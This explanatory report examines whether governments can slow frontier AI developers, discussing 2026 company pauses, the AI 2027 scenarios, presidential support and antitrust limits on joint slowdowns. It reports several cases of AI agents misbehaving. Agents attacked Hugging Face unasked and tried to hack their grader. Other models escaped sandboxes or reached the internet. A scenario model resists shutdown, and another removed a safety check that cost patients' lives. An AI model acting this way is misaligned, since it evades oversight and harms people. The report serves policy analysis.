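# Can a government halt its leading AI developer? Presidential support, legal powers and rival companies' calls for regulation

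## What slowing an AI developer means, and who can do it

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial-intelligence models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are the American companies OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them, and Chinese companies are some months behind. In 2026, models under test broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed parts of their own work that year. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that on 30 November the heads of both companies called for limits on advanced AI. It is much less clear whether a government could impose a slowdown on an unwilling company, especially one the country's leader favoured.

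"Slowing" an AI developer can mean several things. A pause stops a named activity for a time. A condition lets the activity continue once the company has met a requirement, such as passing a safety test. "Pacing", a looser term, spread in the autumn of 2026. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses it to mean controlling when AIs above a set level of capability are created within one jurisdiction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used it in a softer sense in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted companies to take enough time to safeguard their models and align them (make them behave as their makers intend), with outside evaluators to confirm it. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

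### Training, internal deployment and release

A company or a government can intervene at three points in a model's life: training, internal deployment and public release.

Training begins with pretraining, the most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its general abilities from a very large body of data. The product is a set of numbers, the model's weights, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes next, the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards successful attempts. Internal deployment is the company's use of its own model, including to build the next model, whether or not the public has access. Release makes the model available to customers. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei's proposals for legislation would let regulators block a commercial release and, separately, block training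 or internal deployment.

A ban on release restricts only customers' access to a model. The weights stay on the developer's servers, its engineers go on using the model to write code and run experiments, and the next training run can start on time. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count release delays as pacing, because they do not slow the growth of capabilities. A long ban would eventually cost the developer revenue that it needs for computing power. The ban might even protect the American lead, because Chinese laboratories benefit from following American work closely, partly by learning from released models. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow in this way.

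Anthropic's case gives some evidence of how much development goes on inside a company when a model is not publicly released. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

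A rule on internal deployment would slow that loop, though perhaps by less than it seems. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of making a developer wait 60 days before using each new model for AI research. In the forecast, that wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. During the wait, the developer continues its research with the best model already in service, which is only slightly weaker. The exact delays depend on one forecasting model and its assumptions, but whatever the forecast, a rule that covers only the newest model lets the developer keep using the previous one.

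Halting a training run does not remove models that already exist. Customers can still use the released ones, the developer's engineers can still use the internal ones, and smaller experiments continue unless the halt covers them too.

### The pauses that companies imposed on themselves

The first of the 2026 pauses followed a break-in. In mid-July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. The attack relied on stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Amodei described a swarm of agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack,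 and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. The agents were working inside OpenAI's research operation, so a rule about public release would not have applied to them.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) attributes the company's slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also suspended RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it tightened isolation and monitoring. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold on 18 August.

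This stop was partial, since OpenAI soon restored a limited way of running code and continued smaller training runs and evaluations. Even so, OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that the new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the model use it covered.

A second pause came within weeks, when OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in September after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed RL training and the internal running of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments. Some succeeded, moving between systems and reaching the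 live internet through flaws that OpenAI had not known about.

OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

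KTVU reported that OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, and that the company spoke of balancing capability against unauthorised behaviour. Three days later, OpenAI restarted training and internal use of its frontier models.

Anthropic's turn came on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he announced a restriction at each point:

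- **Training:** Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.
- **Internal deployment:** For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on more capable successors. Safety work is exempt.
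- **Release:** Anthropic put off the general release of some frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei acknowledged would win back part of the lost time.

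Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the critical technology blog Tech Trenches, objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The post did find one reason to believe that the schedule had changed. Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its stock-market listing, and a false statement there carries legal risk. An invented delay is therefore unlikely, but the company may have just finished one round of pretraining and would have turned to later stages of training anyway, as a reader suggested under a forum post on the announcement.

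A government would face the same difficulty. It can see a release, but it needs a company's records or a person inside the company to know whether the company has stopped a training run or an internal use.

### Which company is the leader

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He had an interest in making the sacrifice look large, but the autumn's releases fit his description. Anthropic and Google released seven frontier models in about eight weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom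 Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Judgements about who is ahead go out of date just as fast. In September the commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought that other companies would struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. By late November Google was claiming first place for Gemini 4 Neon on an index of coding agents kept by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. This is Google's own claim about one index and does not make it the leader in everything, but it shows that the answer can depend on when the comparison is made and which measure is used.

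A developer can also easily lose its lead by waiting. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

"The leading developer" therefore means whichever company leads on a given date. If a government halts only that company for a few months, a rival may well take the lead. A rule for every company above a capability threshold avoids this, but someone has to set the threshold and measure companies against it.

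### Who could order a stop

In the United States several actors have some hold on a developer, and foreign governments have a little.

- The president directs the departments and can invoke defence statutes such as the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets the president give priority to, direct and fund production for national defence.
- The departments and agencies control export licences, federal purchasing, model testing and investigations of business conduct.
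- Congress writes the statutes, votes the money and can displace state law with federal law.
- The states regulate companies that do business within their borders, so far as federal law leaves them room.
- The courts can order a company to stop when someone with a legal claim sues, and can suspend a government order that exceeds the law.
- Foreign regulators control access to their own markets, but have little direct hold on a training run in an American data centre.

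The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to pace their work, and could set this up quickly. If so, officials' willingness to act is a bigger obstacle than the law. The government has acted against a single model at least once, when an order took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline for 18 days starting in June 2026.

### How to recognise executive buy-in

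The president has authority over most of the federal tools for slowing an AI developer, so whether anyone uses them could depend on the president's attitude to the company. Executive buy-in is a national leader's settled support for a company or industry, shown in decisions as well as words. Observers can test whether such support exists only if they agree beforehand on what would count as evidence for and against it.

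| Sign | Points towards buy-in | Points away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Agencies buy the company's models and keep buying after an incident | Agencies cancel contracts or exclude the company as a supplier |
| Permits | Agencies speed up its data centres, power supply or export licences | Agencies delay or refuse them |
| Appointments | The company's executives or allies receive posts with power over AI | Those posts go to its critics |
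| Enforcement choices | Agencies ignore conduct that would bring another company an inquiry | Agencies investigate the company or issue orders against it |
| Public statements | The leader praises the company or rejects limits on it | The leader attacks the company or calls for limits |

Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. A leader can easily make a statement and reverse it the next day, whereas a contract or a dropped investigation commits the government to something. It can also be hard to tell which company a statement supports. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, President Donald Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounted. Trump was backing the industry's speed against the stated wishes of the head of one of its leading companies, so his response shows support for the industry but is little evidence of how he would treat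 Anthropic, or any other single developer, in a dispute. Better evidence comes from cases in which the leader decided in the company's favour even though doing so had political drawbacks, for example after an incident that embarrassed the government or when a rival had its own allies in Washington.

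## The claim that a president's support puts the leading developer beyond regulation

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, is the best-known statement of the view that a president's support puts the leading AI developer beyond regulation. It describes month by month how an American company might build superintelligence, and how the president's support would keep rivals from having the company slowed down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Futures Project.

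AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants role-play a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. The scenario is its authors' best guess, and they warn that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. Everything it says about presidential support is set in 2027, so it is not evidence of how presidents behave, but it describes a mechanism in enough detail to compare with real cases.

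### How the fictional leader wins the president over

OpenBrain, the leading company in the story, is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. In January 2027 it decides not to release its new model, Agent-2, and only a small circle, including a few dozen government officials, knows what the model can do. In February OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the government's AI Safety Institute. It wants good relations with the executive branch, which is "basically the only actor that can stop them now", and it expects officials to be displeased if they find out some other way.

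The officials are most interested in hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, and the Defense Department sees a critical advantage in cyberwarfare. AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. When somebody mentions nationalising OpenBrain, the president takes the advice of his technology industry advisers, who say this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and only adds security requirements to the company's defence contract. Chinese agents then steal Agent-2, which heightens the sense of a race. By May the president has seen an early version of the next model.

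In *AI 2027*, the trailing companies release models in July that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. They see that they are losing ground and press for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but they fail because OpenBrain has "enough buy-in from the President that they will not be slowed". The scenario covers this contest in one sentence and does not describe which rules the rivals wanted, whom they lobbied or how the president turned them down.

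Most Americans do not share the president's view of OpenBrain. When it releases a cheaper model that same month, 25% approve of the company and 60% disapprove.

### Four statements that events can test

The episode contains four separate statements:

1. Only the executive can stop the leading developer.
2. Rival companies ask for regulation because they are behind.
3. They ask too late.
4. The president's support for the leader defeats their request.

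Secrecy is the main reason to think that only the executive could stop OpenBrain. Legislators cannot easily write a law about a model they have not heard of. In the scenario, Britain's AI Security Institute has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models only before external deployment, so the British government learns nothing about models that OpenBrain uses only internally. The American executive has seen the models, holds the defence contract and directs the agencies.

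Other actors still have some influence in the story. After a leak in October, Congress subpoenas officials and OpenBrain executives. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. Courts and state governments play no part in the main narrative up to that point, although both have powers over real companies. If a court, a state or Congress halted a frontier developer's work against the president's wishes, the statement would be false as worded.

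In the scenario, the rivals have a commercial motive to call for regulation. A company that is months behind loses little from a rule that holds the leader in place, and may gain time to catch up. The president can therefore easily dismiss a safety warning as a competitor's complaint. But this motive cannot explain requests from leading companies, and Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, when Anthropic was among the leaders.

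"Too late" could refer to a political obstacle or a technical one. By July the president has heard from OpenBrain for five months, and his defence officials have plans for its models. If this is the obstacle, the same request might succeed if it were made before the president committed himself. The technical obstacle is the pace of OpenBrain's research. In January its AI triples the speed at which the company improves its algorithms, and by June the speed-up is tenfold, or about a year of ordinary progress every month. A rival six months behind in July is therefore much further behind in capability than one six months behind in January. If that is why July is too late, regulation would have to be in force before AI does most of the research, whatever the president thinks.

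In the scenario, the president has several reasons to protect OpenBrain. His officials want its hacking ability and believe they will "catastrophically lose to China" if they stop developing more capable AI. Share prices rose 30% in 2026, led by OpenBrain, the chipmaker Nvidia and the companies that made best use of AI. The White House points to this boom when the public objects to AI, and halting OpenBrain would put the boom at risk. The agencies also answer to the president, so a rival's request would fail if he overruled the agency it had persuaded.

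Exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, lend some support to the military reason. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on sessions about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do a very wide range of tasks. Participants who thought AGI would give whoever got it first an advantage wanted a more aggressive government response, which would have to bypass the usual procedures. This fits the urgency in the scenario's White House. It does not show that the government would protect the leading company, because an aggressive response could just as well mean taking control of it.

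Even in the story, the government imposes conditions on OpenBrain despite the president's support. In February, it puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. By May, the contract requires security clearances for everyone working on the models, and OpenBrain loses some employees as a result. In August, the White House orders the company to restrict its internet connections further and wiretaps its staff. All these measures protect secrets, and none is meant to slow the research.

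Three months after the rivals fail, a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo suggesting that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned. The government then sets up a joint committee of officials and company leaders to manage OpenBrain. The president's support for the company therefore survives its competitors' complaints but weakens after the scandal. Any comparison of the claim with real events should cover what happens to a favoured company after an incident as well as when its rivals complain.

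### Support as a means of going faster

In August 2027 the White House also prepares in case America loses its lead. If necessary, it would use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain.

OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power at this point, and all American companies together have 70%, which leaves 50% for its American competitors. The plan would raise OpenBrain's share to 50%, so the competitors would lose three-fifths of their computing power. OpenBrain would go from having twice as much as DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, which has about 10%, to having five times as much.

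In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times the computing power makes AI research about three times as fast. On that rule, two and a half times the computing power would make OpenBrain's research roughly one and a half times as fast. This estimate rests on a guess, but it suggests that even a very large transfer would speed up research only moderately. The effect on competition would be greater, because the companies that had asked for regulation would lose much of their capacity to the company they wanted slowed.

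The plan remains a contingency in the main narrative, but it shows that a president's support can go well beyond refusing to regulate. A president who directs computing power, electricity or contracts to one developer speeds up that developer's work and makes the company harder to replace if he later wants to stop it.

### When the competitors are close behind

This reasoning depends heavily on how far OpenBrain is ahead of other American developers. Halting OpenBrain could give China the lead if the nearest American rival is nine months behind, but if that rival is only one month behind, the president can halt OpenBrain and rely on the rival instead.

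AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario with a closer race, in which OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind. All three are under pressure to sell their best models early to bring in revenue and investment. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medication. To make the software faster, the model removes a safety check, and four patients die. NeuroMorph withdraws the model. Congress passes a bill that requires AGI companies to give the Department of Energy their frontier models' weights for national-security testing and authorises $1.5 billion for safety research.

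In October the Agent-4 memo leaks, as in the first scenario. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the president orders OpenBrain's and Elaris's models to test each other under the Department of Energy's supervision. The results are ambiguous, but the experts conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned. The president orders OpenBrain to shut down every running copy of Agent-4. In November he uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. *AI 2027* describes a plan to use the same law in the leader's favour.

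The scenario cannot establish that close competition makes the leader stoppable, because its main author changed other things too. He assumed that the government would react somewhat more competently and that alignment would be slightly easier, and he had Agent-4 resist being shut down. He also gave little weight to the intensity of the race itself, since OpenBrain spends only 3% of its computing power on alignment even in the original story. In his account, competition matters mostly because it brings powerful models to market sooner. People then see what the models do, and the deaths and lost jobs prepare voters and officials to act when the memo leaks.

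In this version, the competitors defeat OpenBrain by merging and offering a model that looks safer in government tests, not by lobbying. The fear of China persists, since the United States falls behind for the first time soon after the shutdown, partly because Chinese hackers had already stolen Agent-4. Kokotajlo found the upheaval and the treaty that ends it a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said that such things happen quite often in the group's exercises.

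The gaps between American companies are narrow in 2026, so the real market looks more like the later scenario. That weakens the case for protecting one particular company more than it weakens a president's reasons for protecting the whole industry. If a president refuses to slow any company, the leader benefits too.

### The dispute over whose interests the story serves

The blogger SE Gyges argued that the original scenario reads like a version of OpenAI's business plan. OpenBrain closely resembles OpenAI, and its American competitors hardly matter. Where an answer is uncertain, Gyges wrote, the scenario uses the one OpenAI would prefer: benchmarks measure real usefulness, computing power decides who wins, and America is in an arms race with China. Gyges attributed this to Kokotajlo's years inside OpenAI, which had shaped what seemed plausible to him, and did not accuse anyone of taking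 money. Gyges also argued that OpenAI gains from talk of an arms race because it justifies government funding and a lack of regulation.

A defender of the scenario replied that it was a prediction its authors hoped would not come true. The leading developer could be any company. In both endings, China refuses to pause and ends up with a misaligned AI, so building the first superintelligence does not help a country unless the AI is aligned. The defender also said that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety, and someone else who knew him added that he had held broadly similar views before joining.

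They also disagreed about what happens to the trailing companies. The defender noted that in one ending the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down five of them and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which might then hire their researchers. Gyges thought this proved the point, since few things could be better for a company than having the government liquidate its competitors.

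Gyges's best evidence of harm was an interview with Vice President JD Vance, who had read the scenario. The columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. His cautious answer is consistent with two readings. Gyges took it to mean that the scenario had made a pause look dangerous. Another participant in the discussion found it encouraging that a vice president had not dismissed the idea, and pointed out that Washington had talked about beating China long before 2025.

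The argument about bias does not refute the forecast, because an assumption can suit OpenAI and still be correct. Gyges's point about the forecast's effect is harder to dismiss. Officials who read that nobody can slow the leading developer, and that slowing it would hand the future to China, may become less willing to try. Kokotajlo moved some way towards this view in 2026, when he told Lawfare that the researcher Richard Ngo might be right to accuse his group of inadvertently reinforcing a harmful story about a race with China.

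The defender also quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the scenario shows "an incompetent government being puppeted/captured by corporate lobbyists", and that a competent government would act differently. This narrows the original claim considerably, since presidential support defeats the rivals in the story partly because its authors expected the government to be weak.

### What the authors proposed in July 2026

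In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Under the plan, all new AI chips go to data centres that inspectors from several countries can monitor. The operators log and publish the research and training done there. Other data centres only answer customers' queries, which stay private. The connections between their chips are slow, so nobody can train a large model there efficiently. Either government could destroy the new training centres if the deal broke down. Axios' *First look* reported that developers would disclose everything except their models' weights.

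The plan still needs a president who wants it. As Kokotajlo explained to Lawfare, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election in the scenario and the winner carries out the policy he or she campaigned on. The candidates have five main options:

- **Plan D:** race ahead as fast as possible.
- **Plan C:** slow down by a few months while keeping ahead of China.
- **Plan B:** slow down and also hold China back, by means that range from export controls to sabotage or military strikes.
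- **Plan A:** agree on a slowdown that each side can verify.
- **Plan S:** shut everything down.

A president's commitment could therefore come from voters as well as from a company's briefings, and voters have a chance to change it at an election. After the Hugging Face break-in, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. These are one forecaster's personal estimates, but they show that he did not think an unrestrained race was the most likely outcome.

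Plan A also tries to limit favouritism. Companies can buy or capture a small regulator, and a regulator can apply harsher standards to a company it dislikes. Kokotajlo argued that published research would let outsiders notice when two companies did similar things and only one was punished. He wanted frontier companies in several countries, because a government that had all of them on its territory could nationalise them and put one person in control. Here the president is himself a danger, whereas in the first scenario he mainly protected OpenBrain.

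A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan had missed the obvious political move. The reader asked why, if voters disliked AI companies and candidates were competing to sound tough, the winner would not simply take the companies over. Semafor reported criticism from the other side, by people who want faster development and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo acknowledged that Washington might ignore the plan, but told Axios it was still good to recommend the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

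By August, Kokotajlo regretted that almost nothing important happens in the United States in the plan until Washington reaches its deal with Beijing. In the plan, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027, but the race continues. People who favour a hard line on China say that America cannot restrain its own companies until China does the same. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he thought it was more realistic for America to act first, because serious rules at home might be easier to pass and would make an agreement with China more likely.

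## Whether a government should be able to halt AI development

The AI Futures Project's Plan A depends on a president who wants to slow AI development. American officials and executives disagree about whether the government should have the power to do that. Vice President JD Vance and David Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI until 2026, have argued that the government should leave its leading developers alone. Amodei wants Congress to pass a law that gives the government the power to halt AI development and limits how officials can use it.

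### The case for leaving developers alone

Vance gave the best-known statement of this case at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, and warned that excessive regulation might "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he also suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors. In its statement on the summit, Anthropic asked governments to enforce the transparency of developers' safety plans.

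The economic part of Vance's argument is that a rule written early, when nobody knows what a technology will do, can prevent benefits that nobody will notice are missing. Amodei concedes much of this. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he cited the point, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. He added that if Anthropic's own safety rules fix a rigid list of requirements for future models, items that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance work while the list omits some of the biggest risks.

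For that reason he had favoured transparency laws until 2026. He changed his mind because one risk was no longer hypothetical. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had shown that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure by finding flaws in software. This is a good answer for hacking, where legislators can now see what they are regulating, but a weaker one for biological weapons and loss of control, which Amodei expects to follow but nobody has yet seen at that scale.

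In October 2025 Sacks made the charge about motives more bluntly, accusing Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In response, *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express cited the economist George Stigler, who had argued half a century earlier that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under.

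Anthropic has a position to protect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that the company was winning the AI race when Amodei called for slowing it, and that it was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. But Karpf's conclusion was nearly the opposite of Sacks's. He thought a race between a few unrestrained companies was likely to lead to the worst outcomes, and he objected to letting the industry police itself.

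The journalist Reed Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's Clark and Amodei were not faking their fears and that the quarrel reflected a real disagreement about the technology. UA.News reported the economist Alex Tabarrok's point that capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas the debate over AI is taking place in public, before voters who distrust the industry.

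Neither reply refutes the charge, because a sincere proposal can still entrench the company that makes it. The content of the rules is better evidence. A company seeking to protect itself would want a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded companies that complied from lawsuits. Amodei opposed both in his November essay, writing that a federal law should mainly set a floor and that complying with it should not free companies from liability. The blogger thezvi quotes these passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress had leaked a month earlier, and one of the company's leading lobbyists then promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state law. The text of the bill that Anthropic finally backs will therefore be a better test than the essay.

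Smaller companies and developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, object that regulation would be harder on them than on large companies, because much of the cost of a licence, test or audit is the same however many customers a company has. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that such burdens would strangle new companies, and that open models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

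Open models also raise a practical problem, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. A regulator that wrongly allows the release of Claude or ChatGPT can reverse its decision, but it cannot undo the release of an open model, so it has a reason to be stricter with open models.

Supporters of regulation usually respond by proposing a threshold. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed exempting companies and open-source projects from licences and audits if their models stayed below a significant level of capability. Amodei's June proposal applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate the large companies that build the most powerful systems, because a threshold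 based on a model's characteristics may soon go out of date. Ball later joined the Trump White House's science office, even though the administration was hostile to broad AI rules.

A threshold protects a start-up with a modest model, but not a small company or an open-source project that reaches the frontier. In that case the two sides disagree more about danger than about competition, because the question is whether anyone should publish the weights of a model that could, for example, help make a biological weapon.

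### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

Opponents of a legal power to halt AI development can reply that nothing prevents companies from slowing down on their own. Sacks made this argument in September 2026, saying that companies might slow down voluntarily but should not expect an antitrust waiver.

That leaves each company to pause alone and lose ground to rivals that keep going. A joint pause would remove this disadvantage. Well before 2026, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and all pause when any one model fails.

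The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, is the obstacle to a joint pause because it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If three developers agree to release nothing above a certain capability before March, a customer who wants a better model in January cannot get one from any of them, and none of the three loses business by waiting. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that such a pact can look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. A good motive does not make the pact lawful, and existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research ventures, give only partial protection.

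Competition officials were sceptical that the companies needed anything more. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collected their comments. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that had assured companies they could share technical information about cyber threats.

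Under the 2014 statement, one developer can probably warn another about a newly discovered attack. The statement does not settle whether developers may coordinate a slowdown by agreeing on how fast to develop models, how capable to make them or when to release them.

The companies have also been unclear about what they need. Amodei asked in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Yet *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would let companies decide together how quickly their customers get better products, whereas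 the waiver Amodei requested would let their engineers share safety information.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, was suspicious of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He said they were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Some members of Congress had similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

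Ferguson's objection is strong if the companies set the pace themselves, but much weaker if a statute does. A law that orders every frontier developer to wait 60 days involves no agreement between competitors, so they need no waiver to obey it. Amodei wrote in September that regulation was the most effective way to pace development because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said he wanted voluntary standards as well because passing laws takes time. On this view, the waiver is a stopgap. Opponents who reject both the waiver and the law leave each company only the option of slowing down alone.

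The Justice Department could help a little in the meantime. It was reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a planned collaboration. But guidance only describes how officials intend to enforce the law, so a customer or rival could still sue unless Congress barred such suits.

### Mandatory testing and a power to block release

Amodei's proposals became more ambitious between June and November. In June he based them on the Federal Aviation Administration, arguing that aircraft, like AI, are essential to a modern economy and can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He said the government should be able to have a frontier model's release "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety".

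The process would begin when a developer trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power. A qualified outside tester would assess the model for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government would then use the results to decide whether the danger was unacceptable and whether to block the model. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights and report serious incidents promptly.

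The results would depend on the quality of the tests and reports behind them. Thezvi, who supports regulation, doubted that Congress could specify a risk report that an unwilling company could not game. He accused Anthropic, for example, of writing one safety framework to satisfy California's transparency law and keeping another for real use. The big laboratories already test their models before release, so a legal duty to test adds little unless someone independent can reject a poor test and delay the release.

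Officials can abuse a power to delay the release of AI models. Platformer reported that critics of the White House's plans to review new models feared the administration would refuse to approve models whose answers it considered "woke", or demand favours in return for approval. The fear had some basis, because the administration had already tried to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to change a Pentagon contract to allow "all lawful use" of its models.

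Amodei proposed confining the power to the four risks and demanded protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", but his essay does not describe that protection. A statute could require published findings, a deadline for each decision and a quick appeal to a court. Without such safeguards, a president could use the power to help a favoured developer by holding back its rivals.

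Another limitation of the aviation model is that an AI system can cause harm before it is released. Certification before service suits aircraft because they are dangerous mainly in flight. A check before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which happened a month after Amodei's essay.

### Extending the power to training and internal use

In July 2026 the letter "Pacing the Frontier" moved the discussion from release to the speed of development. In a passage quoted by AI Futures Project, it asked governments to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Asking for the means to slow down is a more modest request than asking for a slowdown.

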